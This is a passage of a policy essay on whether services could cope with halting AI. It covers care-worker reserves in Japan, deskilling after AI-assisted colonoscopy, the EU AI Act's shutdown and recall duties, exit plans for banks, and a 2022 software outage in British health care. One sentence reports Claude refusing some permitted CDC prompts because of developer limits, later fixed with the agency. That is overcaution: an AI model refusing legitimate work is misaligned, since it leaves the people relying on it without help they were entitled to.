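Anthropic could not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude. The August ruling found it undisputed that the company could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down an installed model. It could not send a correction either, since a new version has to replace the old one completely and pass the customer's tests. If Anthropic had discovered a dangerous defect, it would have had to persuade the Pentagon to act.

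Customers of the ordinary commercial version have less control, because Anthropic's safeguards can sometimes intervene during use. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using that version, because of limits Anthropic had set. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court found no sign of malice. A Japanese hospital that used an American model in the same way could lose some or all of its access because of a decision made in San Francisco.

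It could also lose the model through a decision made in Washington. As written, Hegseth's announcement applied to any company that did business with the US military and made no exception for foreign ones. A Japanese firm supplying an American base could have concluded that it had to stop using Claude in Japan. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban. The California court agreed six months after the announcement, but McNamee reported that some defence technology companies had dropped Claude within days of the announcement.

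A country might also want a halt and be unable to get one. Its regulator could forbid local hospitals to use a foreign model, but would have less power to make the developer repair the model or explain what went wrong. Even a developer willing to stop supplying a model might not be free to do so. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and Trump threatened the company with criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. A government that can force a company to keep supplying the army could presumably try to do the same for other customers it considers important.

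Japan's planned domestic model, from the company Noetra, would reduce these risks, and Japanese officials could inspect it and order changes. Ownership can also make a faulty system easier to replace. The Post Office found Horizon harder to replace because it lacked full rights to the system.

But a government that owns its model still needs staff or a substitute before it can switch the model off. The Pentagon had full control over its installed copies of Claude and still needed about seven months to remove them. Japan's government would also have a reason to hesitate that the Pentagon did not have, because the ministries deciding on a halt would have spent public money on the model and promised the country that it would work.

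If hospitals, warehouses and town halls used only the national model, they would repeat the mistake Michael described, with a domestic supplier. A ministry that kept a tested and approved foreign model as a backup would give up a little independence, but it could switch to that model if the fault were limited to the Japanese one.

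## Who could take the work back: spare workers and lost skills

When no substitute system is ready, people have to do a withdrawn system's work themselves. In the coverage formula, how much they can do depends on the reserve, R(t), and each person's output without the system, h. Japan's reserve for elder care looks small next to the 570,000 workers the country could be missing after a complete withdrawal in 2040, and much of it would arrive late. The evidence on lost skills is mixed, but it is less worrying for experienced staff than for people who learn the job with the AI system already in place.

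### Former care workers and the cost of attracting them

People who have done the job before could help soonest. According to the health ministry's *介護人材確保に向けた処遇改善等*, 12.4% of care workers left their employer in fiscal 2024, which is about 264,000 departures a year in a workforce of 2.126 million. Many of these workers move to another care home, but if half leave the field, five years of departures at that rate would produce about 660,000 former care workers.

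Most of them will have found another job or have a reason not to work. If one in ten returned in an emergency, that would be 66,000 people, or about 12% of the number missing. They could start within days, because they already know how to wash and turn a resident, and Japan's national care qualification does not expire.

Low pay is one obstacle. In 2025 care workers earned an average of 314,000 yen a month including bonuses, compared with 396,000 yen across all industries. The gap grew from 59,000 yen in 2020 to 82,000 yen in 2025, even though the government subsidised several pay rises in that time. Closing it for the whole workforce would cost up to 2.1 trillion yen a year, about twice the total budget for Japan's domestic robot model. The actual cost would be lower because many care workers are part-time.

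New recruits also need training. Japan's introductory care course takes 21 hours, the basic course 130 hours (a little over three weeks at 40 hours a week) and the practitioner course 450 hours (about eleven weeks). Most people who want the national qualification also need three years' experience. An assistant can make beds and carry meals after the shortest course. Experienced care workers often teach the longer courses, and during a halt their employers would want them back caring for residents.

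### Foreign workers, older people and relatives

Japan's main visa for new foreign care workers, the Specified Skilled Worker visa, requires tests in care skills and Japanese. In 2024 the government capped the number of care workers on this visa at 135,000 over five years, or 27,000 a year. The ordinary staffing gap could widen by about 32,000 a year, so even if every place were filled, no workers would be left over to take on AI's work during a halt. The government could raise the cap, but new recruits would still need months to pass the tests and get a visa. Foreign workers already in care jobs are not a reserve, because the formula includes them in H.

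Older people are a larger group. If 1% of Japan's 36 million people aged 65 and over each worked ten hours a week, they would do the work of 90,000 full-time staff. Few could lift residents safely, so they would mostly take over cleaning, meals and paperwork from care workers. The average home-visit care worker is 51, and many of today's care staff will be over 65 by 2040.

Relatives could start on the first night. About 7.2 million people had an official certificate of care need in fiscal 2024. If the 570,000 missing workers each did 40 hours a week, replacing them would take about three hours a week of relatives' time for each person certified. But not everyone has relatives who can provide those hours. Some residents have no family, and others have a son who lives 500 kilometres away. Relatives who live nearby often can't come at three in the morning to turn someone in bed, even if they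 can help on a Saturday afternoon.

| Source | Possible size | Could start within | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former care workers | 66,000, if one in ten returns | Days to weeks | Pay, other jobs |
| Foreign workers | 27,000 a year under the 2024 ceiling | Months | Tests, visas, language |
| People over 65 | 90,000, if 1% work ten hours a week | Weeks | Heavy lifting |
| Relatives | Three hours a week per client would fill the gap | Hours | Nights, distance, their own jobs |

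The first three rows add up to about 183,000 workers in the first year. They would raise national coverage after a withdrawal from 79% to about 86%, if the foreign workers were extra arrivals and everyone worked as well as current staff. The figures for the first and third groups are untested guesses about how many people would respond.

Care employers' ordinary hiring rate of 14.3% implies about 304,000 hires a year, many of them from other care employers. Hiring 570,000 extra people at that rate would take nearly two years, even if nobody resigned in the meantime.

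### Office workers who lose their jobs to AI

AI might itself create a reserve of workers by putting office workers out of work. The recession of 2009 suggests that some of them would go into care. Between fiscal 2008 and fiscal 2009, Japan's unemployment rate rose from 4.1% to 5.2%, and care vacancies fell from 2.20 to 1.33 per applicant, so the shortage of care workers eased but did not end.

Japan now has no comparable pool of unemployed people. Unemployment averaged 2.6% in fiscal 2025, half the 2009 rate, and there were 3.98 care vacancies per applicant. Heavy use of AI also doesn't always put people out of work quickly. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the number of software developers in the United States rose 8.5% in 2025 to a record 2.2 million, although AI tools now write a lot of code. Cheaper software may have led companies to order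 more of it.

An office worker on the average wage would take a pay cut of about a fifth to move into care work. She would also be available only while offices kept using AI, because her old employer would want her back if the government halted AI there too.

### The same people on three lists

If care homes were the only employers that had to switch off a system, they could recruit from freight companies and town halls. But if all three used the same faulty model, they would compete for the same people.

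Suppose a town's care homes, freight depots and public offices each need 100 worker-equivalents and have 70 without AI. Each has an emergency plan that relies on 20 reserve workers, so each expects 90% coverage. If all three plans list the same 20 people, the town has only 230 of the 300 worker-equivalents it needs, and average coverage is 77%. Each plan would have worked when drilled on its own, because the other two services would have been running normally.

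Licences limit the overlap a little. A retired truck driver with a valid heavy-vehicle licence is probably only on the freight company's list, because nobody else needs the licence. Healthy pensioners and unemployed office workers could appear on all three lists.

Relatives create a worse problem, because most of them have jobs. A truck driver who stays home to look after his mother adds to the reserve in care but reduces H in freight. Halting AI in care could therefore delay deliveries even if the trucks used no AI. The services might do better with one shared list, on which each person appears once and tasks that can't wait come first. This list would show a smaller but more accurate reserve than the three separate plans do.

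### Colonoscopy without AI in Poland

Spare workers are less useful if the regular staff have forgotten how to work without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors judge their performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

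*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. As part of a larger trial, the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre, while doctors were getting used to the software.

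The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. After it arrived, they found them in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without it, or 22.4%. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. Taken literally, this means h dropped from 1 to 0.79 in about three months. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software's help become less attentive without it.

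However, the two groups of patients may not have been comparable. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres filled the free places from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would help to show this. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points to the small number of doctors and detection rates well below the American target of 35%.

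The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than they had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference could be due to chance. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that some trials exaggerated the software's benefit because the doctors in the comparison group had already become worse at working alone.

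The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers. If they did lose skill, they probably missed mainly smaller or less dangerous growths.

### Later studies in Japan and Norway

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies tested for the same effect and did not find it.

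Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025) followed doctors at a hospital in Yokohama from 2021 to 2023, after the hospital had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Across 4,712 patients, they found no decline in the doctors' performance in examinations without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas beforehand continued to do well. But three years of extra experience could have hidden a small loss of skill, and the doctors kept practising in the rooms without AI.

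In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial that more closely resembles a halt in AI use. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

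| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The less experienced doctors did better with the software but lost that advantage when the software was removed.

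The trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The studies also differ in design, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital that switched off its software might perform worse for a few weeks and then recover, which would hinder a halt less than a permanent loss would.

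None of this applies directly to care workers or town hall clerks, and most of the doctors had learned to work alone before AI arrived. A service can also lose skill through staff turnover, even if no one forgets anything. Suppose 12.4% of a care home's staff leave each year, regardless of experience, and their replacements learn the job only with sensors on. After ten years, about 27% of the staff would remember working without sensors. If the others had an h of 0.7, average h would be 0.78, about the same as in the Polish study. The decline would be slower in practice, because the newest workers are probably the most likely to leave and some recruits will come from homes without sensors.

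### The enrichment paradox

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that lost skill could become almost impossible to recover. Their mathematical model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1: people's skill, S, and the share of work they delegate to AI, D. (The paper uses H for skill, but here H already means the number of staff.) Skill changes as follows:

dS/dt = α(S + ε)(1 − S)(1 − D) − βSD

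The first part is learning. People learn at a speed set by α, but only from the share of the work they still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn faster when they already have some skill to build on, and more slowly as they approach full mastery. ε, set at 0.01, stands for schools and training that can teach people who have no skill. The second part is forgetting. People forget at a speed set by β, and they forget faster as they delegate more.

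A second equation describes delegation:

dD/dt = γ(K − S)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

K is the AI's ability compared with a human expert's. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, at a speed set by γ, and when others around them delegate, at a speed set by δ. As they delegate, their skill falls, which makes the AI look even better. The "paradox" is that a better tool can make the combined system of people and tool more fragile.

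In simulations with 100 people, this loop made average skill drop suddenly as K rose. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and 0.16 at a K of 0.90. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85. GPT-4 reached it in March 2023 by their measure, which uses scores in exams and coding tests, though they concede that these scores may overstate what AI can do in real work. A robot that can only patrol and carry things would be far below the threshold for nursing care.

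In this model, people with no skill left can still relearn, but they start very slowly. With the AI off, D is 0, and someone at zero skill learns at a rate of 0.01α. At half skill the rate is about 0.26α, roughly 25 times as fast. Solving the equation shows that going from zero to half skill takes about 4.6/α.

The answer therefore depends mostly on α. Park and colleagues estimated it at 0.013 a year from mathematics scores in 15 countries, which implies a recovery time of about 350 years, in line with their warning that it could take centuries. That rate is too slow for care work, because ordinary recruits learn much of the job within months. Care home staff who had forgotten how to work without machines could probably relearn at a similar pace, as long as somebody could still teach them. The danger is greatest when work takes years to master and the last people who know how to do it have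 retired.

The evidence for forgetting is also thin. For medicine, Park and colleagues took their forgetting rate, β, from the Polish colonoscopy study alone. At that rate, 2% a week, doctors who delegated completely would lose about 65% of their skill in a year. Neither the Yokohama nor the Norwegian study found a loss nearly that large, though the doctors in those studies kept up some practice.

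Park and colleagues write that existing evidence supports their estimates of how fast skills decay but not their main result, the threshold, which they call "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". In their simulation, doing a fifth of all work without AI raised average skill by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. Skill passed 0.5 only when people did two fifths of their work unaided.

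### Is ageing really the cause?

Critics of the demographic argument can argue that companies adopt AI because it is cheap and their competitors use it, so a country with plenty of young workers would become just as dependent. The evidence mostly supports this objection for office software.

Microsoft estimates that in early 2026, 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the United Arab Emirates, which has a young population, compared with 31.1% in Germany and 30.2% in Italy. Japan ranked 48th. Israel has the highest birth rate of any rich country and South Korea the lowest, yet their shares were almost the same, at 38.1% and 37.1%. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, found that use rises strongly with GDP. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that within almost all of 35 European countries, workers in jobs better suited to AI were more likely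 to use it.

These figures include anyone who has used a chatbot, so they measure use rather than dependence. But they make it hard to argue that ageing leads countries to use generative AI.

Industrial robots, by contrast, have spread more in countries that aged faster. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) compared countries between 1993 and 2014 and found that ageing, measured as the ratio of workers over 56 to those aged 21 to 55, explained about 35% of the variation in robot adoption. A 10-percentage-point rise in this ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period.

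Automation might also have changed who lived in a country, for example by attracting or driving away migrants, so the economists predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates, which later robots could not have affected. They found much the same result. They think factories bought robots because of a shortage of middle-aged and younger workers for manual jobs. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, Japan 13.8, Germany 17.1 and South Korea 19.7.

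Ageing still leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained, and cost and competition could account for much of it. Acemoglu and Restrepo also studied factories, not care homes, and found no similar effect for computers. Their result depends on the mix of ages in the workforce, not on whether the population is growing or shrinking. Their findings support the idea that ageing countries will buy more machines for physical work, such as lifting residents, but give little reason to expect those countries to buy more software for town halls.

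### Workers who lost their jobs and workers who were never born

Whatever a country's reasons for adopting AI, ageing affects how easily it can find people to take the work back. According to MIT News' *Study*, robots in Germany mostly made up for a shortage of workers, while more of those in the United States displaced existing workers. After a halt, an American factory could try to rehire the people it had displaced, but a German factory would have fewer former workers to call.

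Suppose two services each need the work of 100 people and now employ 60 alongside an AI system. The first laid off 40 people when it bought the system. The second bought it because it could not fill 40 posts. If both lose the system a year later and 36 of the first service's 40 former workers return, the first can cover 96% of its work and the second 60%.

That advantage shrinks as the former workers retire or settle into other careers. If a tenth of them became unavailable each year, only 14 would be left after ten years, and coverage in the first service would be 74%. By then a younger country relies more on its school leavers than on the people it laid off. Training them takes weeks for some jobs and years for others. Japan will have fewer school leavers to train each year.

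An ageing country can raise pay to attract workers from other jobs. But with Japan's unemployment at 2.6%, most of those workers would leave a vacancy behind, perhaps in a warehouse that had also just switched off its robots. The main way to add workers without taking them from another Japanese employer is to recruit abroad. The United Arab Emirates already staffs most of its economy with foreigners. Japan could admit far more people than its present ceiling allows, but it would have to start years before a halt for them to know the language and the residents in time.

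## Rules and preparations that keep a halt possible

Few employers will hire staff years in advance for an AI fault that may never appear, but governments could require them to prepare. So far, the law does much more to stop a faulty AI system than to keep a service running without it.

### The EU's duty to stop a faulty system

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Some of these stand alone, in fields such as hiring, public benefits and critical infrastructure. Others are safety components of regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out who has to stop such a system:

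- Under *Article 14*, the supplier must design it so that the person overseeing it can override it or bring it to a halt "in a safe state".
- Under *Article 20*, a supplier with reason to think the system breaks the Act must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.
- Under *Article 26*, an organisation that uses the system must have trained people with the authority to oversee it. If it has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use without undue delay and tell the supplier and the regulator.

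A national regulator that finds a breach can order the supplier or user to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. Under *Article 3*, "withdrawal" only stops further supply of a system, while "recall" takes it out of use.

Regulators have had this power since 2 August 2026, but an order depends on a breach, and the main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A freight company could therefore go on using an old system outside these rules for years. The exemption covers the systems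 that companies have had the longest time to become dependent on. (Other product-safety laws still allow recalls, for example of medical devices.)

Some care technology may escape the strictest rules. Under the 2026 regulation, a system meant only for convenience, automation or a more efficient service has no safety function, and the supplier decides what the system is meant for. A supplier could describe a bed sensor as a way to save staff a walk, even if some homes have stopped their night rounds because of it. The strictest rules might still cover the sensor, because danger to people from a failure also counts under the Act. Machinery, which would include many lifting robots, is no longer under the full high-risk regime, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. The Commission has to write separate AI requirements for machinery that apply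 by August 2028.

Even with every duty in force, the Act would do little to keep a service that depends on AI running after a halt. A lifting robot that halts in a safe state must not drop the person it is holding, but the supplier doesn't have to arrange for anyone to lift the next resident. Under *Article 15*, suppliers "may" use backup plans to make a system robust, but they don't have to. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, devotes part of its robustness guide to these plans. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the ability to interrupt AI from the ability to recover afterwards, and the Act deals almost entirely with interruption.

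In fifteen working days, a care home could call in some former workers, but it couldn't recruit abroad or, judging by the Pentagon's experience, replace an AI model. A home that can't manage without its sensors also has a reason not to notice that they may be dangerous, because it would then have to switch them off.

The widest halt would come through Article 93 of the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Hospitals, warehouses and town halls might all lose the same model in one week. The Commission can discuss the problem with the developer first, but the article doesn't require the Commission to find out which services depend on the model.

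### Exit plans for banks

Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required EU financial firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. The strategy must allow for a supplier that fails, delivers worse service or loses the contract, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 28.8*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2024) also requires firms to write an exit plan for each such contract and to review and test it periodically.

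The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to be able to leave a technology provider without disrupting their business, breaking other rules or harming the continuity and quality of their service, according to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026). RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* warns that a firm may have the right to end a contract but be unable to leave in practice, as the British Post Office was with its Horizon IT system.

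A similar rule would be useful for hospitals, care chains and town halls, but it would need two changes. DORA mainly covers trouble with a supplier, so a bank might plan to move to a second company whose product runs on the same AI model, which wouldn't help if the model were faulty. Banks can also plan an orderly move over many months, whereas a safety fault might require a service to stop using the system the same night. An exit plan for an AI system should therefore name the model behind each product and state how much work the service could still do on the first night, after a week and after three months.

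### Japan's fee cut for care homes without a plan

Japan already cuts the basic fees of care providers that have no continuity plan for infectious disease or for disasters. Under a rule introduced in 2024, with exemptions until March 2025, residential homes lose 3% and most other care services lose 1%. The plan must show how the provider would keep its service going and return to normal.

The rule doesn't mention the recall of a faulty system. The closest provision is in the health ministry's guidance on disaster plans, which includes a question about what providers would do if their computers stopped, for instance in a power cut, and suggests keeping records by hand. Homes that use the 0.9 staffing exception also need emergency cover and regular equipment checks. But a power cut usually ends within days, so a home can get through it by asking all staff to work longer, which it couldn't do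 for a six-month recall.

The ministry could close the gap by adding a third emergency to the list: the loss of any system that the home relies on to meet its staffing level. This would take little extra work, because providers already write the plans and local authorities already ask to see them. However, a written plan doesn't show that a home could carry it out, and a small home might copy a template.

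### What happened when Advanced went offline

In 2022, British health and care services had an unplanned test of working without some of their software. On 4 August, the software company Advanced discovered that criminals had broken into its systems to encrypt data and demand a ransom. It disconnected its health and care products from customers that same day to contain the attack.

Call handlers at NHS 111, the health service's non-emergency phone line, had used one of Advanced's products to pass callers on to out-of-hours doctors. They switched to pen and paper and gave the details by phone or email, and callers waited longer. Advanced began reconnecting the handlers within weeks. About a dozen mental health trusts lost their electronic patient records for longer, some well into the autumn. Care homes and home-care agencies lost software for managing residents' records and staff rotas.

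No AI system was at fault, but the outage resembled the sudden recall of a shared product. The services stayed open because they still had their staff. In the coverage formula, H did not change, but h fell more in some jobs than in others. A call handler can write down a caller's symptoms almost as well as type them, but a psychiatrist who can't see a patient's history can't recreate it by working harder. A recent copy of the records, stored where the supplier's failure couldn't affect it, would have helped more than extra psychiatrists.

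The work also continued after the software came back. At the end of August, doctors told the BBC that processing the piles of paper could take months. If each day on paper creates two hours of typing and a team can spare one hour a day for it, the backlog from four weeks on paper takes eight weeks to clear. Coverage on the night of a halt does not include this later work.

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, fined Advanced £3.07 million in March 2025, about half of what it had first proposed. It found that the attackers got in through a customer's account that did not require a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. It also found that Advanced had not searched its systems thoroughly for weaknesses or installed security fixes properly. The attackers took data on 79,404 people, including details of how to enter the homes of 890 people receiving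 care. The regulator was enforcing data protection law, so it assessed Advanced's security but not whether its customers had been ready to work without Advanced.

### Five preparations and what each adds

Suppose a service needs the work of 100 people and employs 70, with an AI system doing the rest. Without the system, each person does 90% of their normal work, so a sudden halt with no reserve leaves only 63% of the needed work covered. The table shows how much each preparation would help on its own.

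| Preparation | Coverage after a halt | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | |
| 5% more staff | 66% | The extra staff also work at 90% |
| Regular drills | 70% | Staff learn to work at full speed without the system |
| Second supplier | 82% | It already runs half of the service |
| Earlier version | 94% | It does 80% of what the current system does |
| Withdrawal by region | 96% on average | One region in ten stops at a time |

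Going back to an earlier version of the software is the cheapest way to keep coverage high, because the supplier has already built it. This helps only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes both before and after a software fix, so going back would not have solved the problem. An old version may also have security holes or be unable to read records that the new one created. The service can check for these problems by running the old version every month on a copy of one day's work.

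A second supplier's product must run on a different model and be ready before the halt. If the half-staffed town hall had tested and approved a second system and needed only a week to switch, its backlog would be half a week of work instead of three and a half months. The town would have to pay for two contracts, and its clerks would have to know both systems. The second system would not help against a flaw that both models share.

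**Withdrawal by region or use.** The 96% average includes one region at 63%, but a mobile team can go there. Suppose ten regions of this size share a team of 30. If all ten stop using the system at once, each gets three people and reaches 66%, whereas a region that stops alone gets all 30 and reaches 93%. But stopping one region at a time leaves the faulty system on in the others, and if each region needs a week, the last one keeps it for nine weeks. That may be acceptable for a moderate fault but not for one that could kill people any night. Nine weeks is also longer than the EU's 15 working days, which is a problem unless the regulator accepts restrictions on use as a correction in the meantime.

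Withdrawing a system from some uses before others avoids some of this delay, because tasks that can wait, such as a town hall's tax checks, can stop everywhere on the first day. As in the Philips recall, people who can't manage without the system should get help first and keep access to it the longest.

Drills raise h and may limit the loss of skill that the colonoscopy studies looked for. They also let a service measure h instead of guessing it. A care home could run a drill by leaving the sensors on but sending their alerts only to a supervisor, who steps in if staff miss something dangerous. Four such nights a year would be about 1% of nights. The health ministry could add a drill to the yearly checks for homes that use the staffing exception. Services in the same town should sometimes drill together, in case their plans list the same people.

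A **legal minimum for staffing** raises H. It is the only one of the five measures that still helps if every available model has the same flaw and staff already work at full speed without AI. It adds the least in the table because 5% is a small number of people.

Services are unlikely to maintain such a floor voluntarily. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, argue that competing organisations try to minimise the combined cost of human review, AI use and delay, so they keep cutting human review as AI gets cheaper. They conclude that outsiders have to set the limits. However, their model assumes this pressure rather than measuring it. Many Japanese care homes have kept their staff after buying technology, though the finance minister's advisers want to lower the bonuses that reward them for doing so.

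### The price of 5% more staff

The 60-resident care home from the earlier examples needs 20 care workers and nurses under the ordinary rule, or 18 if it uses sensors. Staffing 5% above that lower minimum means employing 18.9, almost one extra full-time worker.

At the average care wage of 314,000 yen a month, the extra 0.9 of a post costs 3.4 million yen a year. Adding 15% for the employer's social insurance brings this to 3.9 million, or about 180 yen per resident per day. If basic fees average 6,800 yen per resident per day, roughly the standard rate for someone with a medium level of need, the home receives 149 million yen a year. The extra staffing would take 2.6% of that.

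The existing 3% fee cut for having no continuity plan would cost this home 4.5 million yen. If the ministry applied the same cut to homes without the extra staff, hiring those staff would cost slightly less than the penalty.

With 18 workers, the home could cover 90% of the work after a recall, and with 18.9 it could cover 94.5%. Keeping all 20 would cover 100% but cost 8.7 million yen, the full amount the home saves in wages by using the exception.

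A floor of this kind helps least in the homes that depend most on the sensors. In the government's night trials, a home that used its whole gain to cut staff would keep 72 of every 100 night workers. Requiring five per cent more would raise its coverage without sensors only from 72% to about 76%. The ministry could instead require every home to keep enough people to do, say, 85% of the work with the system off. The first home would already meet that standard. The second, which cut staff, would have to keep 13 more night workers for every 72 it has.

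### Can a country short of workers afford a reserve?

The obvious objection is that Japan is buying these machines because it can't find staff, so it has nobody to put in reserve. Money doesn't help a home that can't hire. If a home with 18 workers had to keep 5% more staff than the minimum required with sensors, it could take only 57 residents instead of the current 60, leaving three people without a place.

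In return, fewer people would have to leave during a recall. Under the ordinary rule, 18 workers can look after 54 residents, so a home with 60 would have to move out six people and a home with 57 only three. If a year-long recall happened once in 20 years, the floor would take away 60 years of care-home places to save three. The extra staff time would improve care on ordinary days, but the floor would be very poor insurance. I think the objection is right for a home that would still have 90% coverage after a halt, and that drills and an earlier version of the software are better choices there.

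The home could also keep a reserve of former employees on call. It needs two more workers after a recall, or 80 hours a week, which five people could cover by working two eight-hour shifts each. If only half would come when called, the home needs ten on its list. Paying all ten for two days of practice a year, at about 1,800 yen an hour, would cost 290,000 yen, compared with 8.7 million for two permanent posts. The former employees would be less reliable than permanent staff, and their other employers might object, but they could keep their other jobs until a recall.

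Homes can also share a reserve of workers. Ten homes of this size would need 20 extra workers if all their sensors failed together. If five of the homes bought sensors from a second manufacturer with different software, a fault in one product would affect only five homes, and a shared reserve of ten workers would be enough. The homes would have to agree on this before they bought the sensors.

The case for a reserve is strongest for tasks that can't wait. Suppose five neighbouring care homes have each replaced one of their two night workers with a robot. Each home has ten residents who need two people to turn them twice a night, which takes ten minutes each time. If the robots stop, the homes need 1,000 minutes of a second person's help each night, just over two eight-hour shifts. Three travelling workers could provide it, with time to drive between the homes, so the homes would not have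 to keep five extra people on duty every night. The regulator could require the homes to have those three on call before it lets any of them give up its second night worker, while the people who know the job still work there.
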